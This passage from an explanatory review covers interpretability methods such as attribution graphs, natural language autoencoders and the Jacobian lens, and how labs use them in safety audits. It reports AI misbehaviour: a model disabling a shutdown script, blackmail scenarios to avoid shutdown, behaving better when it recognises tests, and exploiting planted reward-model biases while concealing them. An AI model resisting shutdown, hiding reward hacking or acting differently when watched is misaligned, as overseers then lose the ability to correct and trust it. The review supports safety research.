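| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Twenty-seven nodes are still too many for anyone to hold in mind, and by this measure they leave out over 40 per cent of the explanation. Grouping them reduces the number further, but researchers use their own judgement to choose the groups. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the short account of Dallas, Texas and Austin simplifies an explanation that was already simplified.

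Narrower features also make it harder to find general rules. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all 12, so this set of features had no single "say *during*" feature. The features in larger transcoders were even less general. A diagram that explains one of these prompts may therefore do little to explain another.

Labeling features takes care as well as time. In the addition study, the researchers could check their labels by plotting each feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based only on examples of text. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing any total that ends in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expected their labels to be less accurate for vaguer subjects,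 such as subtle differences between kinds of refusal, where such a plot is impossible.

### The state of the methods in 2026

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* traces many of these difficulties to weak foundations. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature, and it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true or only a useful assumption. Dictionary learning also describes the activations that enter and leave a network's calculations, but not the weights that perform those calculations. The features it finds depend on the text used to train the dictionary. For example, dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations have one.

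Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They list several problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. They think it is not yet clear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the dangerous failures that tests of behaviour miss.

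However, the methods have become easier to use. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, several groups have rebuilt attribution graphs for open models, so researchers outside Anthropic can now trace circuits.

Language models can also do some of the work that took people hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort the features in a graph into groups based on their descriptions. By automatic measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, it found a group for the intermediate step. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that also writes and tests explanations of the graphs. This automation makes it practical to examine many more graphs. Patel and colleagues processed 1,000 from Wikipedia text so that another model could pick out the interesting ones for people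 to read. But sorting the features in a graph cannot recover those the dictionary missed.

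## Using AI models to explain AI models, from 2023

People do not have time to study a large network's neurons one by one. Language models read much faster, so researchers began using them for this work. A person then reads only the model's summary and has to decide whether to believe it.

In an influential early attempt in 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

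### Scoring an explanation

The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads some passages, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It sees the explanation and some text, but not the real activations, and guesses the activation on each token.
3. A program compares the guesses with the real activations.

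The score is the correlation between the guessed and real activations. It is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "A ferry left Dover" are 0, 8, 0 and 4, and we want to compare three explanations.

| | A | ferry | left | Dover | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real activations | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
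| Guesses from "sea travel" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.99 |
| Guesses from "boats" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Guesses from "place names" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.17 |

"Sea travel" is the best explanation because it accounts for the weaker response to Dover. A real test uses far more text, since almost any explanation can fit four words by chance.

A low score may mean that the explanation is bad, that the simulator made poor predictions from a good one, or that the neuron has no short explanation. This is one reason to be cautious about the project's figure of 1.7 per cent interpretable neurons. A high score does not show how the neuron affects the rest of the network, and even features from networks with random weights can score highly.

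### Turning an activation into text and back

Labels for single neurons don't explain how the neurons combine. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the whole activation, meaning the full list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer.

A system developed at Anthropic uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the description left out something important, the rebuilt activation should be further from the original.

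The researchers train both copies to reduce the rebuilding error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser produces words, which no one can adjust by a tiny amount, so it learns by trial and error: it writes descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a good copy. The measure of success is

variance explained = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

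If the original activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones have an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the mean would score 0.

This training goal does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the rebuilding improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They admit that this request "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. This initial training gave a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to 0.6 to 0.8.

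The two copies could also have developed a private code, in which the order of the points or odd word choices carried information that a human reader would miss. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

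### From a description to a cause

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned the language long before the answer began. In one case they mentioned "Russian" before the user had written "vodka", the most obvious clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

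The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Circuit tracing had shown an earlier Claude model planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 did the same. The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice and the carrots to cheese. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. This worked roughly half the time, and "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the usual rhymes.

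Adding something related to mice might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became much more common, though the edit contained no odd numbers. However, the model's behaviour in this experiment depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

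### Does the model know it is being tested?

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in simulated situations where it could do harm, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test, but it could also suspect one without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. Another AI model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Its judgements matched the researchers' own on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

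Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the most striking results. The table adds a figure from the paper for Anthropic's own coding sessions.

| What the model was doing | Responses with signs of awareness |
| --- | --- |
| Problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of whether it would do damage while coding | 16% |
| Real coding sessions at Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
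| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test of damage while coding, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Both coding sessions were about designing tests, so the judge had a reason to flag them.

A response counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so small error rates matter. If the verbaliser wrongly mentioned a test for one token in 200, about 22 per cent of responses would count as aware. The low figure for real conversations shows that such mistakes are rare in ordinary chat, but they could be more common in text that looks like a benchmark. The coding sessions are a better comparison for a coding benchmark, and 26 per cent is still far above 4 per cent.

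The 26 per cent figure is harder to interpret. One description counted as a sign of awareness stated that the text was consistent with the SWE-bench format, but a model can recognise a familiar type of problem without concluding anything about who is watching. The verbaliser is a copy of the same model, so it can also recognise the benchmark and might have added the name itself.

The researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. The measure also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. But on the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, partly because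 50 random tokens from a long response can miss the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

### Looking for a planted motive

In another experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because their colleagues had deliberately trained the behavior into the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The colleagues first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models gave higher grades to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

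An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to investigate. It won if it discovered the common cause, which was that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

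In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the added chocolate and read descriptions of adding chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not to their common cause.

The advantage depended on the conditions. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model turned up references to specific biases but not to reward models. The one that worked was trained on a layer just before the midpoint. The tool also did not help agents find significantly more of the strange habits. When agents could search only the early training documents, including the invented ones, a plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

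An 85 per cent failure rate also means that an unsuccessful audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has one, and that an audit would find it 15 per cent of the time and never report one that wasn't there. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still about 46 per cent (0.425/0.925). Repeating the audit would help if the runs were independent. If each run had a 12 per cent chance of success, 20 runs would have about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. But an auditor who didn't already know the answer would then have to pick the right report out of 20.

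### False statements in the text

The verbaliser's output often includes invented details. In the rabbit example, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing similar. Given a passage about Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details, and that statements were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true statement made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too inconsistent to show whether any single statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

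An invented claim about a model's thoughts is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, because the reader has no original text to check it against. The researchers measured only errors about the text, so their rules of thumb may not apply to statements about what the model was thinking.

The descriptions are also long, at 500 tokens each. Describing every token of a 500-token answer would produce about 250,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. The method saves a person from reading numbers, but someone who wants to cover a whole conversation has to rely on another AI model to read the descriptions.

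### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool developed at Anthropic that takes less compute and does not need a second language model. It lists the words that an activation tends to make a model produce, immediately or later.

The lens relies on slopes, as gradient descent does. Suppose an activation contains only two numbers. Raising the first number by 0.01 raises the model's score for "basketball" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another, so the slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. The slopes for the second number are 1 and −1, which average to 0. If the activation is (4, 5), the lens gives "basketball" a score of 2 × 4 + 0 × 5 = 8. The real lens averages over a thousand texts, which removes effects peculiar to one text. It also includes effects on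 later tokens and scores every token in the vocabulary.

Counting later tokens matters because models often prepare information before using it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, gives the example of a model that reads the name Michael Jordan and looks up basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. An older method, the logit lens, is more likely to miss this because it treats every activation as if it came from the last layer.

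When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein from its sequence.

To check that the model uses these concepts, the researchers swapped one for another and looked at whether the answer changed. For example, to complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model would have to identify France before it could answer "Paris". Swapping such an intermediate concept changed the answer. The reviewer considered a simpler explanation, that France and Paris share a general "Frenchness" and the swap just replaces this. If so, swapping Paris should work as well as swapping France, but in the middle layers swapping the country worked better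 than swapping the answer. However, in a reproduction with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

The reviewer found the results on arithmetic especially convincing. In a problem such as (3 + 4) × 2, the model has to compute 7 before 14. The intermediate results appeared in successive groups of layers, in the expected order. Another method identified the same groups.

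The lens can show only concepts that match a single token, so it misses many others. According to Barez and colleagues, its readings are most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The reviewer expects it to miss concepts and produce false alarms. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model.

One reader of the review tested the lens on a model that followed hints without saying so. The lens did not produce the false alarms the reader had expected. It scored 0.746 at detecting the hidden behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counted words in the transcript. This difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

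### Opening the box or adding another

A natural language autoencoder adds a second black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbaliser to write a particular sentence, and its weights are as hard to read as those of the model it describes. The 26 per cent figure depends on the model under test, the verbaliser, and the judge model that graded the descriptions. The Jacobian lens is easier to examine because its formula is short and fixed, but the slopes it averages still come from layers that nobody fully understands.

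People can rely on an instrument without understanding it if they can check its results. Reconstruction is a useful check because a description unrelated to the activation could not help to rebuild it. But a reconstruction that explains 70 per cent of the variance leaves 30 per cent unexplained, and no one knows whether the missing part is trivial. A false statement can also pass the check if it is close enough to the truth, such as one that names the wrong king from the right dynasty. And an activation contains information about the text as well as anything the model concludes from it, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the verbaliser described the conclusions correctly.

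If editing a description changes the model's answer, that is stronger evidence, because it shows that the edited idea corresponds to something the model uses. But each experiment tests only one idea and may disturb others. The reviewer of the Jacobian lens raised this problem about experiments that suppressed words such as "fake" during safety tests. The model behaved worse with these words suppressed, possibly because it no longer represented the situation as a test. Suppression also makes the model less likely to write the words, which could itself explain the change, because what a model writes affects what it does next.

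Experiments that change a network can also mislead when researchers lack a good comparison. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many spots that some passed by chance. Testing 10,000 spots with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this study, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that even experiments that change a network can produce plausible explanations when its weights are random. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to say how uncertain it is.

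Researchers already know the secrets they plant in a model, which makes these secrets the fairest test of an explainer. However, the model with the chocolate habit had learned about its biases from documents that described them in plain English. A motive that arose by itself during training might never have been described in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, for example, that a model may be unable to describe a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) even when other methods can detect it.

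They also see an advantage in using the verbaliser rather than asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested. A deceptive model could lie in its answer, while training rewards the verbaliser for including whatever helps to rebuild the activation. This gives some reason to expect honest descriptions, but nobody has shown that they would stay honest if the model were trying to deceive its examiners.

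In the examples above, the best support for the explainer's descriptions came from evidence outside the explainer. The descriptions suggested that something in the training data was making Claude answer in Russian, and the researchers found it. In another case, the model ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and correctly reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. In both cases, the evidence holds without the description. There is no such evidence for what a model believes about being tested, so that claim still rests on the explainer and on indirect checks.

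### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it no longer aimed to work out everything that happens inside a network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report real but partial progress and say that a nearly complete account still seems far out of reach. They prefer to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

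Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They didn't need a full explanation of the model to do this, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction.

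Nanda and colleagues also criticise their own earlier work. They spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders, without knowing what a smaller error would let anyone do. They say they learned far more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were often disappointing.

Researchers could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute priority, it always allowed the shutdown.

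That approach works only while models write down their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason Anthropic's team has made a similar change. The team used to work mainly on explaining networks fully, by splitting them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

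Lindsey gives other practical reasons. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Researchers have struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but have had more success turning activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

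Critics think the change of direction could do lasting harm. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge every project by whether it beats a simple method on a task, they will keep the projects that improve a score rather than those that produce understanding. It says natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, since nobody can trace an explanation to its source and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

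Practical tasks can show how often a team's tools find motives that somebody planted, but not how often they miss motives that nobody knows about. A fuller understanding would also help with this problem. Nanda and colleagues describe a version of it, in which a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but fail against a model that deceives strategically.

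The disagreement is partly about how much work a full account of a network would take. If Cammarata is right that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them, that work would be less than the laboratories had assumed when they changed course. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should keep doing open-ended science, though they disagree among themselves about how many. Lindsey's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.
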